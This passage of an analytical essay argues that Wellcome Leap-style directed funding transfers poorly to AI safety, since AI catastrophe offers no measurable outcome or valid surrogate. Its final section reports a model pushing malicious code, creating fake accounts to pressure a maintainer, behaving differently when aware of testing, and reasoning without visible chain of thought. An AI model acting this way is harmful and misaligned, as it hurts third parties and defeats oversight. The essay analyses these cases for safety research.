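# Why health-outcome philanthropy may transfer poorly to directed AI safety funding

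## How directed research philanthropy works and why AI safety funders look to it

Funders usually pay for scientific research through grants. A scientist proposes a project, reviewers score it, and the funder pays the scientist to run it more or less independently. In directed research philanthropy, a charity instead chooses a goal, hires someone to pursue it, and pays teams of researchers for projects that should together achieve it. The charity funds this work through directed programmes, which are time-limited sets of research projects that it chooses and steers towards one stated goal.

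*Funding Breakthrough Research* (Azoulay, Fuchs and colleagues, 2018) traces the method to the US Department of Defense, which created the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA, now DARPA) in 1958, the year after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik. The ARPA model later spread to American agencies for homeland security, intelligence and energy, and a British charity applied it to health in 2020. It has also begun to spread to AI safety research, which aims to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, whether through their own behaviour or through misuse.

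### From the director's appointment to the end date

The health version is Wellcome Leap, a US non-profit. The Wellcome Trust founded it in 2020 and has since invested $635 million in it. Two former heads of DARPA, Regina Dugan and Ken Gabriel, led it at the start, and Dugan still does. In six years it has run 18 programmes, most with budgets of about $50 million, in 36 countries.

Wellcome Leap starts a programme by hiring a director for a fixed term of three to four years. The director is usually five to ten years past their last degree and has already built a product, a company or a research centre. According to Leap, the director identifies the work needed to achieve the result, holds a competition for it, contracts organisations to do it and makes "all the major program decisions" from then on.

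The next step is to set the goal, and its wording matters. Wellcome Leap's *In Utero* (2022), a $50 million programme on stillbirth, aimed to measure, model and predict development in the womb well enough to halve stillbirth rates, without any increase in births that doctors bring on early. Delivering a baby ends its risk of stillbirth, so without that last condition a programme could meet its target through more inductions and caesareans. Leap cites an estimate that when birth is offered at 39 weeks, more than a thousand women have an induction or caesarean for every stillbirth prevented.

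Leap then divided the goal into four areas of work: new measures and biomarkers, ways of gathering data from large numbers of pregnant women, predictive models, and cheap tools for screening and prevention. The modeling teams incorporate the new measures, test them on women the data-gathering teams have recruited, and report the results to the other teams every six to nine months.

Wellcome Leap selects projects quickly. In 2026 it invited proposals to reformulate existing antibiotics so that they spare gut bacteria and still cure the infection. UC Santa Cruz's *Open Call* (2026) lists abstracts due on 15 May, feedback on 30 May, full proposals due on 29 June and decisions on 29 July, 75 days after the abstract deadline. Up to $50 million was available, with no set number of awards. Under Wellcome Leap's *Proposal Guidelines* (2025), applicants must state target objectives, intermediate assessments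 and milestones (results due by a set date, on which further funding may depend), with a budget for each activity.

Applicants need not form a consortium. Leap prefers small teams with deep and sometimes narrow expertise, and the director brings them together. Outside reviewers read the proposals alongside the director and Leap's staff, according to Wellcome Leap's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), and the chief executive oversees the process. In Research Professional News' *The Wellcome Trust's spinoff fund takes off*, Gabriel said that Leap would not take its $50 million and "parcel it out in 50 pieces". The director of its first programme expected to work with 10 to 15 laboratories.

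Teams chosen for funding sign contracts. Each institution first accepts a master agreement covering intellectual property, ownership and publication for all future projects, which leaves only the work and its cost to negotiate, often within days according to R&D World. This saves time, but Leap says it prefers contracts to grants because it expects the work to change. Milestones move, teams leave or join, and the director can end a team's funding because of its results or how it works with the other teams. The In Utero program asked its data-gathering teams to be able to add a new measurement within weeks. Lead researchers meet twice a year, and programs end three years after the kickoff meeting, though In Utero kept the option of a fourth year.

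Two of Leap's programmes give an idea of what a funder gets for its money. Its programme on quantum computing for biology closed in April 2026 after 30 months and $40 million of research funding. Leap had set aside up to $10 million for prizes, including a $5 million grand prize for beating the best conventional methods. It awarded one prize of $2 million, to a team that ran its application on a real quantum computer and showed a path to larger ones. The result was disappointing but easy to judge, because Leap had set the criteria for winning in advance. In Utero, which Leap still lists among its current programmes, is harder to judge. It has produced candidate blood tests and a way of imaging the retina to predict complications, but not yet the fall in deaths that justified the programme. In October 2026 the Gates Foundation and Leap committed $100 million to a follow-on programme. Wellcome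 Leap's *UZIMA* (2026) describes it as an attempt to show, over the next decade and in selected countries, that stillbirth rates can fall by half.

### What the model consists of, and where it fits

Azoulay and colleagues, all of whom had worked on the National Academies' review of the energy agency ARPA-E, reduced the ARPA model to four elements. First, the organisation is flexible, with few layers of management, freedom to hire outside civil-service rules, and staff on short terms. Second, programme directors design the programmes themselves. At ARPA-E, a director may spend up to 18 months of a three-year contract looking for a neglected problem and turning it into a target. One such target was the $100 per kilowatt-hour that the agency required of grid storage projects in 2010, which the industry later adopted as a benchmark. Third, directors choose projects on their own judgement, sometimes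 against reviewers' scores. Fourth, they manage projects actively, with quarterly reports, revised budgets and the power to cancel.

They suspect that the practices only work as a set. A director who can back risky projects but not stop them will accumulate failures, and one who can stop projects but had no say in their design has little basis for stopping them. They present this as a conjecture, and nobody had tested how the practices interact.

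The same paper sets out which problems are "ARPA-ble", a much narrower set than the model's reputation suggests. A field needs a mission that breaks down into quantifiable goals and sub-goals, with some way of tracking progress towards them. Its technology should be young. The paper borrows the S-curve to explain this: performance improves slowly with the first research effort, then quickly, then slowly again as the technology matures. The ARPA model suits the early part of the curve, where a technology exists but few people have explored it and much improvement remains. Finally, something must be hindering the move from invention to use, because a directed programme adds little if firms would bring the idea to market anyway.

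Azoulay and colleagues picked the BRAIN Initiative of the US National Institutes of Health, which aims to revolutionise understanding of the human brain, as a case that fails the test. It has a mission, money and plenty of young technology, but they doubted that it suits the model because there is no practical way to measure how well scientists understand the brain. They add that an ARPA-style agency never pursues understanding for its own sake, though a project may need it to produce a working technology. Leap's leaders draw the boundary more broadly and place their programmes where the search for understanding and the search for use overlap. The difference matters for AI safety because much of the research is an attempt to understand how the systems work at all.

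Some health research also fits the ARPA model poorly. Azoulay and colleagues note that a new energy technology needs a great deal of capital and faces established competitors from the start, whereas new drugs have an established route, in which a start-up runs the early trials and a larger firm buys it out. By that reasoning, an ordinary drug programme is a weak candidate for the ARPA model, and stillbirth, which the Gates Foundation and Leap call underfunded and overlooked, is a much better one. The health model that AI safety funders might copy therefore suits only some areas of health.

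The DARPA model's record is less settled than its admirers imply. Azoulay and colleagues found that empirical evaluation of it "remains elusive", partly because the successes that would justify it are too rare for any short-term measure to detect, and partly because DARPA has let almost no researchers into its archives. Leap describes the model as proven over more than sixty years. Wellcome says it should deliver in five to ten years what would otherwise take 20, and has set Leap a target of producing a small number of breakthroughs by 2030.

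### AI safety research and the people who pay for it

AI safety research covers many kinds of work. Some researchers try to understand what is happening inside a model. Others build evaluations, which test what a model can do or tends to do. Still others look for ways to keep a misbehaving model from doing damage. Funders acknowledge that the boundaries are loose. Schmidt Sciences' *SAFE AI Research Agenda* (2024), for example, opens its definition by conceding that the term is not "well-defined" and that no universally agreed set of safety properties exists.

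AI safety funding has grown very fast. The largest funder, Coefficient Giving (until recently Open Philanthropy), committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and training new people in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and expects to pass $1 billion in 2026, according to its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026). Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) gives rough estimates for the whole field as of 1 November. Its 2025 figure for Coefficient is higher because it includes two of Coefficient's funds in full, and some money is counted twice because funders also fund one another.

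| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 | How the money goes out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409m | $1bn | Mostly grants that staff seek out; some open calls |
| OpenAI Foundation | none | $250m | No application route for AI safety |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60m | $200m | Advice to large donors; occasional calls |
| Macroscopic | $30m | $100m | Mostly grants that staff seek out |
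| Astralis Foundation | no figure | $100m | No unsolicited requests |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35m | $64m | Application rounds with part-time recommenders |
| Lightcone Commons | none | $45m | Rolling applications with part-time evaluators |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10m | $20m | Calls for proposals |

No entry in the last column describes a directed programme. The nearest thing for most researchers is the open call, in which a funder names the topics it cares about and invites anyone to apply. Open Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals* (2025), for example, offered roughly $40 million over five months across 21 research areas, from techniques for making models forget dangerous knowledge to the theory of why they generalise as they do. Applicants first submitted 300 words and could expect a reply within two weeks. Grants typically ranged from $50,000 to $5 million, and projects from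 six months to two years. Staff starred their favourite areas but wrote that the list reflected what their evaluators knew and did not rank areas by importance.

The 2025 call differs from a directed programme in how its projects relate to each other and who controls them once they are funded. Speed is not a difference, since Coefficient recently approved a $10 million grant 12 days after the first conversation. Azoulay and colleagues sort funders by where the ideas come from and who steers the work. In the ARPA model the funder supplies the ideas and steers the work, while the Howard Hughes Medical Institute leaves both to the scientist. The 2025 call falls in between, as does the Gates Foundation in their description, because the funder chooses an area and researchers explore it freely. Work in all 21 areas could succeed without the results ever being combined, and there is no common target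 that would reveal this. The same is true of Coefficient's newest call, *Project Tailwind*, which seeks founders of new safety organisations and lets them decide what gets done.

Governments have gone further. In Britain, ARIA runs *Safeguarded AI*, a £59 million directed programme, while the Alignment Project, which UK AISI runs with a coalition of companies and charities, has made 60 awards from a £27 million pool through ordinary grants. DARPA, which invented the ARPA model, runs *AI Forge* jointly with the US National Science Foundation. It pays for university research on interpreting models' inner workings, controlling models, and hardening them against hostile inputs. AI Forge is a hybrid, because a forum of people from industry, universities and government picks and manages the projects, whereas a classic DARPA programme would give that job to one director.

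### The case for copying the health model, and the doubt

Directed research appeals to AI safety funders partly because they are short of grantmakers. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, an essay by a Coefficient Giving grantmaker, describes dozens of philanthropists hoping to place tens of billions of dollars within several years, most of it waiting on a tiny number of people able to vet proposals. Giving one able scientist $50 million and three years looks like a way to avoid that wait, but directed programmes use more expert attention per dollar. A Leap director places about $17 million a year, while a new grantmaker, by the same essay's estimate, will move more than $30 million in the first year. Directed programmes could best ease the shortage by attracting people who would take a three-year post but not a career in grantmaking.

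The better argument for directed funding is that a director's extra attention could improve the research. Schmidt Sciences' *Advancing the Fundamental Science of Trustworthy AI* describes a young field in which many demonstrations of unsafe behaviour are isolated and remedies that work on one family of models fail on another. Grants do little to fix this, but a director could use contracts to require broader testing. For example, a team with a new method for detecting deception might have to try it on models that a rival team has trained to deceive. The director could also stop failing work early and move its money elsewhere, which matters especially to funders who think AI could transform society within a few years.

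The field also seems to meet two of the conditions that Azoulay and colleagues set. Its technology is young. It also faces an obstacle between research and use, arguably a bigger one than in drug development, because basic safety research earns little commercially and its benefits spread to everyone. In its launch notice for the defence programme, *AI Forge* (2026), DARPA similarly justifies public money on the grounds that many of the problems that matter most for national security go underexplored because they have no immediate commercial application.

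The remaining difficulty is the demand for quantifiable goals, and defenders of the transfer have a decent answer to that too. Between a quarter and a half of stillbirths have no known explanation, but Leap still set a numerical target and paid people to find out what they needed to know along the way. On this view, a directed programme can start before anyone understands the mechanism, and AI safety need not share the fate of the BRAIN Initiative, because its purpose is to prevent harm rather than to understand AI for its own sake.

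But that answer depends on having an outcome to measure, which stillbirth has and AI safety may lack. A stillbirth is the death of a baby after 28 weeks of pregnancy, before or during birth. There are nearly two million a year, and a doctor can record one without knowing its cause. The AI harms that worry safety funders most have mostly not occurred, so there is no rate to halve. The scholarly chapter *AI extreme risk mitigation philanthropic sector* says that harms that may appear only in the future can't be studied, and that funders get little useful feedback on which strategies work. A director could set a target for evaluations instead, such as halving the share of tests in which a model deceives its user. But Schmidt Sciences considers many of today's evaluations brittle and easy to "train to", so a team might hit such a target without reducing the danger.

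Counting outcomes is only one of the difficulties in applying Leap's approach to AI safety. Stillbirth remains the same outcome throughout a programme, but the AI models under study may be obsolete by the third year. Leap's teams can recruit pregnant women from the general population, whereas the most capable AI models belong to a few companies, which decide who may examine them and how closely. Everyone on Leap's programme also agrees that the aim is for babies to be born alive and well, while AI safety researchers do not yet agree on an equivalent aim.

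## How a health programme measures whether it worked

To find out whether a programme has halved stillbirths, evaluators must decide which deaths count, record them, and estimate how many there would have been without the programme. Medical researchers have good methods for this, but the methods are slow and need many patients. Health programmes therefore often rely on quicker measures, some of which have proved badly misleading.

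### Counting stillbirths

The standard stillbirth figures come from a United Nations group led by UNICEF, the UN children's agency. The group counts stillbirths from 28 weeks of pregnancy, per 1,000 total births. UNICEF gives a world rate of 14.3 for 2023, down from 22.6 in 2000, with national rates ranging from 1.7 to 34.9.

These rates are estimates, because many stillbirths are never officially registered. The UN group collects data from registers, hospital records, household surveys and research studies, drops the data that fail its quality checks and adjusts the rest to the 28-week definition. It then fills the gaps with a statistical model that uses related facts about each country, such as access to health care. One country in three produces no good-quality data on stillbirths, according to UNICEF's *Standing Up for Stillbirth* (2025).

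A reported stillbirth rate depends heavily on the definition used. Rediff's *India's Stillbirth Rates* (2026) describes an analysis of India's national health survey that found 12.8 stillbirths per 1,000 births counting from 28 weeks of pregnancy, 16.2 from 24 weeks and 22 from 20 weeks. A country with these rates that switched from the 20-week count to the 28-week count would report a 42% lower rate, even if the number of stillbirths had not changed.

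The UN figures will be of limited use for judging Uzima, In Utero's follow-on programme, which the Gates Foundation and Leap announced on 12 October 2026. Its first phase will test tools for pregnancy and labour over three years, and the funders expect to choose the first set by early 2027. The UN group produces its estimates only every other year. In August 2026, Our World in Data's *Stillbirth rate* (2026), which republishes them, had no figures later than 2023, and its next update was expected in June 2027. The group also has no current plan to report rates for regions within countries, according to Leisher, Wojcieszek and colleagues (2026) in *Ending Preventable Stillbirths and Improving Bereavement Care*. A programme that starts in selected hospitals will have to do much of its own counting, and if it records deaths that used to go unreported, the rate may at first appear to rise.

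Accounts of the target differ too. Sassmannshausen (2026), in *New $100 Million Initiative To Halve Stillbirth Deaths*, describes the aim as halving the global number of stillbirths, whereas Leap's announcement gives it as halving rates in selected countries. The global target is much more ambitious, and a falling rate does not guarantee that it will be met. In many countries in sub-Saharan Africa, the number of stillbirths has held steady or grown while the rate fell, because the rise in births offset the decline.

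The evaluation also has to allow for the existing trend, since the world rate fell by about 2% a year between 2000 and 2023. At that pace it would drop by 18% over Uzima's decade without Uzima, while halving it would take a fall of nearly 7% a year. Anyone who only compared the rate before and after would credit the programme with lives that other improvements had saved.

### How many pregnancies a trial needs

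The usual way to separate a treatment's effect from the trend is a randomised trial. Researchers assign women by chance to new care or usual care and then compare the endpoint, which is the outcome they have chosen in advance to decide whether the treatment worked. For a yes-or-no endpoint such as stillbirth, a standard formula gives the number of pregnancies needed in each group:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

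Here p₁ is the risk of stillbirth under usual care and p₂ the risk under the new care. The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% significance level, meaning that if the new care has no effect, the trial still has a 5% chance of showing one. The 0.84 corresponds to 80% power, an 80% chance of detecting the effect if it is real.

Suppose the new care halves the rate from 14 per 1,000 to 7. Then p₁ is 0.014 and p₂ is 0.007, the term in square brackets is 0.02076, and the squared difference is 0.000049. The formula gives 7.84 × 0.02076 ÷ 0.000049, or about 3,300 pregnancies in each group. With the latest world rate of 14.3, the figure is about 3,250. The researchers would expect roughly 46 stillbirths under usual care and 23 under the new care, so the result of a trial of more than 6,600 pregnancies would depend on about 70 deaths.

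The answer depends heavily on the setting and the size of the effect. The table applies the same formula to UNICEF's regional rates and to a smaller reduction.

| Stillbirths per 1,000 births | What it represents | Pregnancies per group |
|---|---|---|
| 22.2 falling to 11.1 | Halving the rate in sub-Saharan Africa | 2,100 |
| 14 falling to 7 | Halving roughly the world rate | 3,300 |
| 14 falling to 10.5 | Cutting roughly the world rate by a quarter | 15,500 |
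| 2.6 falling to 1.3 | Halving the rate in Western Europe | 18,100 |

A single tool is unlikely to halve stillbirths. Dugan (2025) says in *It's time. Women have waited long enough* that a blood test from In Utero could predict certain complications with more than 80% accuracy as early as 12 weeks. Leap links the complications its new tests target to about half of all stillbirths. If a test caught four-fifths of those cases and doctors then prevented every death among them, stillbirths would fall by 40%. In practice doctors would not prevent every death, so a trial of one such test would have to be large enough to detect a much smaller effect.

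Trials that randomise whole hospitals or clinics need even more women. Researchers often have to use this design because staff can't easily give one patient the new kind of care and the next the old kind. Women in the same clinic share its staff, equipment and local conditions, so each extra woman there adds less information than a woman elsewhere would. The required sample grows by a factor of roughly 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of women per clinic and ρ measures how alike their outcomes are.

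Semrau, Hirschhorn and colleagues (2017) faced this problem in a trial across 120 clinics, reported in *Outcomes of implementing a coaching-based WHO Safe Childbirth Checklist program in India*. They wanted to detect a fall from 60 bad outcomes per 1,000 births to 51. With women randomised individually, the formula above gives about 10,100 per group, but they planned for 85,982. With more than 1,400 women per clinic, a ρ of only 0.01 would have multiplied the sample by about 15, but pairing similar clinics offset part of that increase.

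Wellcome Leap knew all this when it launched In Utero. In its call for proposals, it estimated that trialling new stillbirth tests would take tens of thousands of women, and it described testing on that scale as the main obstacle in the field. It asked for ways of reaching 10,000 or more women in future but did not expect any study of that size within the programme. Although In Utero's goal was to halve stillbirths, Leap never planned to measure within the programme whether stillbirths had fallen, so its teams had to work towards something they could observe sooner.

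### Surrogate endpoints and Prentice's criteria

A surrogate endpoint is a quicker or cheaper measure that researchers use in place of the outcome they care about. In Utero asked teams to test new measures in between 40 and 1,000 pregnant women. At the world rate, 1,000 pregnancies would include about 14 stillbirths, and 40 would probably include none. For early studies, Leap therefore let teams use signs of a baby in trouble, such as brain injury, acidic blood in the umbilical cord, a low score on the standard health check five minutes after birth, or restricted growth.

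All of these signs may be associated with stillbirth, but that is not enough to make them good surrogates for judging a treatment. The statistician Ross Prentice proposed a much stricter standard in *Surrogate endpoints in clinical trials* (1989). He defined a surrogate as a measure for which a test of whether the treatment affects the measure is also a valid test of whether it affects the true outcome.

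He turned this definition into conditions that researchers can check against data. Let Z be the treatment group, S the surrogate and Y the true outcome. In the stillbirth case, Z could be new or usual care, S whether the baby's growth is restricted, and Y whether the baby is stillborn. For a yes-or-no outcome the conditions are:

- P(Y | S, Z) = P(Y | S). Among babies with the same growth, the risk of stillbirth is the same in both treatment groups.
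- P(Y | S) ≠ P(Y). A baby's growth says something about its risk of stillbirth.
- When the treatment changes S, the average of P(Y | S) differs between the groups. The changes in growth must not raise the risk for some babies by exactly as much as they lower it for others.

Prentice's own version follows the same logic but deals with outcomes that unfold over time, so it uses the death rate at each moment and the surrogate's history up to then.

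The first condition does most of the work. In general, the risk of stillbirth in a treatment group is the risk at each level of growth, weighted by how many babies are at that level. If the first condition holds, this becomes:

P(Y | Z) = Σ P(Y | S = s) × P(S = s | Z)

Treatment now appears only in the last term, so if the new care leaves babies' growth unchanged, it must leave the stillbirth rate unchanged too. The treatment's whole effect on the true outcome has to act through the surrogate.

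An invented example shows how demanding this is. Suppose that 10% of babies have restricted growth and face a stillbirth risk of 50 per 1,000, while the other 90% face a risk of 10 per 1,000. The overall rate is 14 per 1,000. A new treatment halves the share of babies with restricted growth, to 5%. If Prentice's conditions hold, the overall rate falls to 12, so halving the surrogate cuts stillbirths by only a seventh. But suppose the treatment also causes 3 extra stillbirths per 1,000 births, whatever the baby's growth. The overall rate is then 15, higher than without the treatment, even though the surrogate has still halved.

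Prentice deliberately required only a yes-or-no link between the two measures, because he thought a link between the sizes of the effects would be much harder to apply. This matters for a goal like Leap's, which specifies an amount, because a surrogate that meets his conditions can show that a treatment affects stillbirths without showing that it halves them.

Later statisticians found further gaps. *Novel Criteria to Exclude the Surrogate Paradox and Their Optimalities* (2016) deals with treatments that harm patients even though they improve the surrogate on average and improving the surrogate is good for patients on average. For example, a treatment might make most babies slightly heavier and a few much lighter. Average birthweight would rise, but so could stillbirths, because the risk is concentrated among the smallest babies. This could happen even if Prentice's first condition held perfectly.

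To check the first condition, researchers need data on the true outcome. They have to compare stillbirth rates between treated and untreated women whose babies have the same surrogate result, which they can do only after enough stillbirths have occurred in both groups. Validating a surrogate may well take a larger trial than testing the treatment directly, because researchers are looking for differences within subgroups. Even then, finding no difference may only mean that the trial was too small to detect one.

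A surrogate saves time only if researchers can reuse it, and Prentice warned that this works only for similar treatments. A measure based on blood pressure readings might stand in for heart disease when comparing drugs that lower blood pressure, but is unlikely to do so when comparing drugs that lower cholesterol, because those work differently. Researchers therefore have to check the surrogate again for each new kind of treatment. AI safety researchers would face the same problem with any evaluation they used as a surrogate, and they have no agreed outcome to check it against.

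Few researchers rely on Prentice's conditions alone. Molenberghs (2002) notes that they are hard to verify and match Prentice's definition exactly only when the endpoints are yes-or-no. *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial reports (CONSORT-Surrogate)*, a set of reporting guidelines, calls the conditions conceptually important but "of limited usefulness in practice". One common alternative is to pool many trials and check whether the treatments that changed the surrogate most also helped patients most. This gives a better idea of how much a change in the surrogate benefits patients, but it needs even more data on the true outcome, since every trial must have measured both.

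### When the surrogate improves and patients do not

The best-known warning comes from heart medicine. In the 1980s, doctors knew that heart attack survivors with frequent irregular heartbeats were more likely to die. Several drugs suppressed these beats, and doctors were already prescribing them, reasonably expecting them to save lives. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested whether they did.

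The trial's organisers first gave patients the drugs openly and kept only those whose irregular beats the drugs suppressed. They then randomly assigned these patients to continue on a drug or take a placebo. *Mortality and Morbidity in Patients Receiving Encainide, Flecainide, or Placebo* (Echt, Liebson and colleagues, 1991) reports the results for the 1,498 patients in the comparison of those two drugs with placebo. After an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on a drug (8.3%) had died, against 26 of the 743 on placebo (3.5%). The drugs more than doubled the death rate in patients chosen because the drugs had improved the surrogate outcome, the suppression of irregular beats.

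The irregular beats did predict death, which met one of Prentice's conditions, but they did not account for the drugs' whole effect on deaths, as another condition requires. The drugs also affected the heart in another way, and most of the extra deaths came from fatal rhythm disturbances, which doctors had hoped to prevent. More data on irregular beats would not have revealed this. The researchers found out because they counted deaths, and a trial of about 1,500 people was enough because deaths were fairly common and the effect was large.

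Stillbirth research has had a similar, though much less dramatic, disappointment. Between 30% and 55% of women who have a stillbirth notice their baby moving less in the week before. A Norwegian project encouraged women to report this and doctors to act on it, and stillbirths fell from 3.0 to 2.0 per 1,000. *Awareness of fetal movements and care package to reduce fetal mortality (AFFIRM)* (Norman, Heazell and colleagues, 2018) tested a similar package in 33 hospitals in the UK and Ireland, which adopted it at randomly chosen dates. Women received a leaflet, staff received training, and hospitals followed a plan for scanning babies at risk and delivering them where necessary.

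The trial covered 409,175 pregnancies. Its surrogate for stillbirth was the share of births in which an unusually small baby was still in the womb at 40 weeks. That share fell clearly, from 2.0% to 1.5%. Stillbirths fell from 4.40 to 4.06 per 1,000 births, a change too small to distinguish from chance. After adjustment, the results were compatible with anything from a 25% reduction in the odds of stillbirth to a 7% increase. The package may have prevented some stillbirths, but the evidence for this was much weaker than the improvement in the surrogate suggested.

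Meanwhile, caesareans rose from 25.5% to 28.4% of births, and inductions from 35.9% to 40.7%. A team with these results would also have broken In Utero's condition that doctors should not bring on more births. Leap cited this trial in its call for proposals and concluded that mothers' own sense of movement is too imprecise and that frequent objective measurements would do better. That may be right, but a better warning only saves a baby if doctors can act on it effectively, and false alarms lead to extra interventions. If a complication affects 50 in every 1,000 pregnancies, and a test is right 80% of the time both for women who have it and for women who don't, the test would correctly flag 40 women and wrongly flag 190.

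The measures in the Indian checklist trial are closer to a directed programme's milestones. Its coaches helped staff follow a World Health Organization checklist of essential practices at birth, and the Gates Foundation paid for the work. The coaches made an average of 42.1 of the 43 planned visits to each clinic. Two months in, coached staff carried out 73% of the practices that observers checked, compared with 42% in the other clinics. A programme director would have had good reason to continue the funding based on those figures.

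The researchers also telephoned the families, visited those they couldn't reach by phone, and obtained outcomes for 99.7% of the 157,689 women who took part. The mother or baby died or became seriously ill in 15.1% of cases with coaching and 15.3% without. Stillbirth rates did not differ significantly either. Semrau and colleagues strongly rejected the conclusion that the practices are worthless, since each has its own supporting evidence. They suggested that the improvements may have been too small and patchy, with proper hand hygiene still at only 35%, and that staff may have lacked the skills or supplies to deal with complications. Either way, the milestones were accurate but were a poor guide to whether patients were better off.

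A surrogate can remain in dispute even after large trials. In Alzheimer's disease, a protein called amyloid builds up in the brain, and several drugs remove it. In 2019 Biogen stopped two trials of one such drug, aducanumab, because the drug seemed bound to fail. A later analysis found that patients on the high dose had declined more slowly in one trial but not in the other, although the drug had reduced amyloid in both. None of the US Food and Drug Administration's outside advisers voted to accept the favourable trial as sufficient evidence that the drug worked. The agency approved it anyway in June 2021, because it judged that removing amyloid was reasonably likely to help patients. Three of the advisers resigned. Biogen announced in 2024 that it was giving up the drug.

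The next drug, lecanemab, made amyloid look like a better surrogate. *Lecanemab in Early Alzheimer's Disease* (van Dyck et al., 2023) reports a trial that followed 1,795 people for 18 months. Those on the drug worsened by 1.21 points on an 18-point scale of memory and daily functioning, and those on placebo by 1.66. Supporters see this as evidence that clearing amyloid slows the disease. Critics doubt that patients or their families would notice a difference of 0.45 points, and they point to the brain swelling and bleeding that the drug can cause, which an amyloid scan is not designed to measure. Because the trial's main endpoint was patients' memory and daily functioning, with amyloid as a secondary measure, it could narrow the argument from whether removing amyloid helps patients at all to whether it helps enough to justify the risks.

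### Wellcome's test for 2030

The Wellcome Trust will judge Leap as a whole by whether it has produced "a small number of breakthroughs" by 2030, not by a clinical endpoint. The breakthroughs should change practice or thinking in a field, transform how people tackle a health problem, and open up new areas of research. They should also arrive in five to ten years instead of 20, and others should take them up for further funding, development or commercialisation.

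Nothing in this list requires a fall in deaths or illness. In Utero can already claim to meet the part about further funding and development. In January 2026 the women's health organisation Medicines360 agreed to develop In Utero's blood tests and retinal imaging. Uzima will also build on In Utero's technologies, though half of Uzima's initial money comes from Leap. Whether a breakthrough would otherwise have taken 20 years is a matter of opinion, because nobody can observe what would have happened without Leap.

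A loose test makes sense because Wellcome expects some programmes to fail and has no common unit for adding up the results of the others. Leap's women's health programmes alone aim to halve stillbirths, halve women's lifetime risk of Alzheimer's disease, and cut the time it takes to diagnose and treat heavy menstrual bleeding from five years to five months. Most of this work will also take more than a few years to benefit patients. So even in health, the funder will rely largely on expert judgement to assess the whole portfolio.

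For a single programme, though, researchers can check that judgement against what happens to patients. Veronica Adamson of Leap said at Uzima's launch that what matters is "how many babies actually go home healthy", not how many devices the programme develops. Wellcome could reasonably count In Utero's blood test as a breakthrough by 2030. But if Uzima then introduces the test in some districts before others, and stillbirths fall no faster where women have it, the test will have failed to achieve Leap's goal.

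## Why AI safety has no equivalent outcome measure

AI safety funders worry most about a catastrophe in which an advanced AI system, acting on its own or misused by someone, kills a great many people or permanently takes control away from humanity. No such catastrophe has happened, so funders can't use a count of them to tell which safety research is working. Researchers also can't cause one in order to study it, and if they did, there might be nobody left to use the results.

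Researchers also cannot check whether a surrogate outcome is valid, because Prentice's criteria and the later methods all need cases of the true outcome, and no global AI catastrophe has occurred. A programme can measure how often a model deceives its testers, but there are no data on how much reducing that rate would lower the risk of catastrophe. There is also no comparison group, because a global catastrophe would affect everyone, whichever safety methods some companies had adopted.

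The problem is less severe for evaluations of what a model can do, because a model that breaks into a realistic computer network clearly has that ability. But Coefficient Giving wrote in a call for proposals that it feared these evaluations weren't mature enough for the role governments and companies expected them to play. It wanted tests that could "rule in" a serious risk as well as rule one out, and it acknowledged that researchers often struggle to tell whether a score matches real-world performance. A safety programme would also need to measure what a model tends to do when it has the chance to cause harm, which is much harder.

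### Karnofsky's four reasons

*AI Safety Seems Hard to Measure* (2022), by Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, is an early statement of the difficulty. Karnofsky wished that AI safety research were like car safety research, where crash tests give engineers a fairly good idea of what would happen on the road and the worst mistakes end in a recall. He put medicine in the same group because he thought each stage of drug testing predicts the next reasonably well. That is generous to medicine, given its record with surrogates, but researchers can count deaths in the last stage. He gave four reasons why AI safety might not work this way, and there is now some evidence on each.

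He called one the Lance Armstrong problem, after the cyclist who won the Tour de France seven times while hiding his doping. If researchers change how they train a model and then see fewer deceptive acts, the model may have become more honest, better at deceiving, or better at judging when it would get caught. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests models before release, faced this problem after Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 acted against real people during a UK AISI cybersecurity test in July 2026. Both investigated and found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they tested. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), the two organisations disagree about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because the models were aware of the test.

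In the King Lear problem, a model behaves well while people can still switch it off and badly once they can't. Lear's daughters flattered him until he had given them the kingdom. The version of Karnofsky's essay on his blog, Cold Takes, adds the example of Volkswagen, which programmed engines to switch on their emissions controls only in the laboratory. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times as much nitrogen oxide. Karnofsky guessed that regulators caught this by testing cars on the road and working out how the device operated, but nobody should test an AI system by giving it a real chance to disempower humanity. He hoped that researchers who had ruled out deception could just ask models what they would do. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) gives some reason for doubt. In simulations of the July test, Mythos 5 frequently attacked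 in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people.

The lab mice problem was that the models of 2022 were too weak to show the behaviour researchers wanted to study. Karnofsky wasn't sure that a model could learn to deceive its supervisors even if someone trained it to. He expected this difficulty to pass, and it largely has. AISI (2026) describes how Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. A directed programme could now measure deception, which it could hardly have done in 2022, but the measurement is harder because models able to deceive can also recognise a test.

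The last reason is the first contact problem, which is that methods that work on roughly human-level systems might fail, without any visible sign, on systems far beyond human ability. Nobody can test this yet, but one way of monitoring models is already getting weaker as they improve. Researchers and automated monitors read a model's chain of thought, the text in which it works through a problem before answering. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on UK AISI's findings, says that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing down any working, compared with about six minutes for the best earlier model. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), Pachocki and colleagues at OpenAI expect written reasoning to become harder to monitor as models grow more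 intelligent.

### How many tests it takes to rule out a rare failure

Even a model with nothing to hide would be hard to certify. Suppose that each use of the model carries the same small chance p of a serious failure, independently of every other use. The chance of seeing no failures in n trials is then (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a clean record would turn up only 5% of the time:

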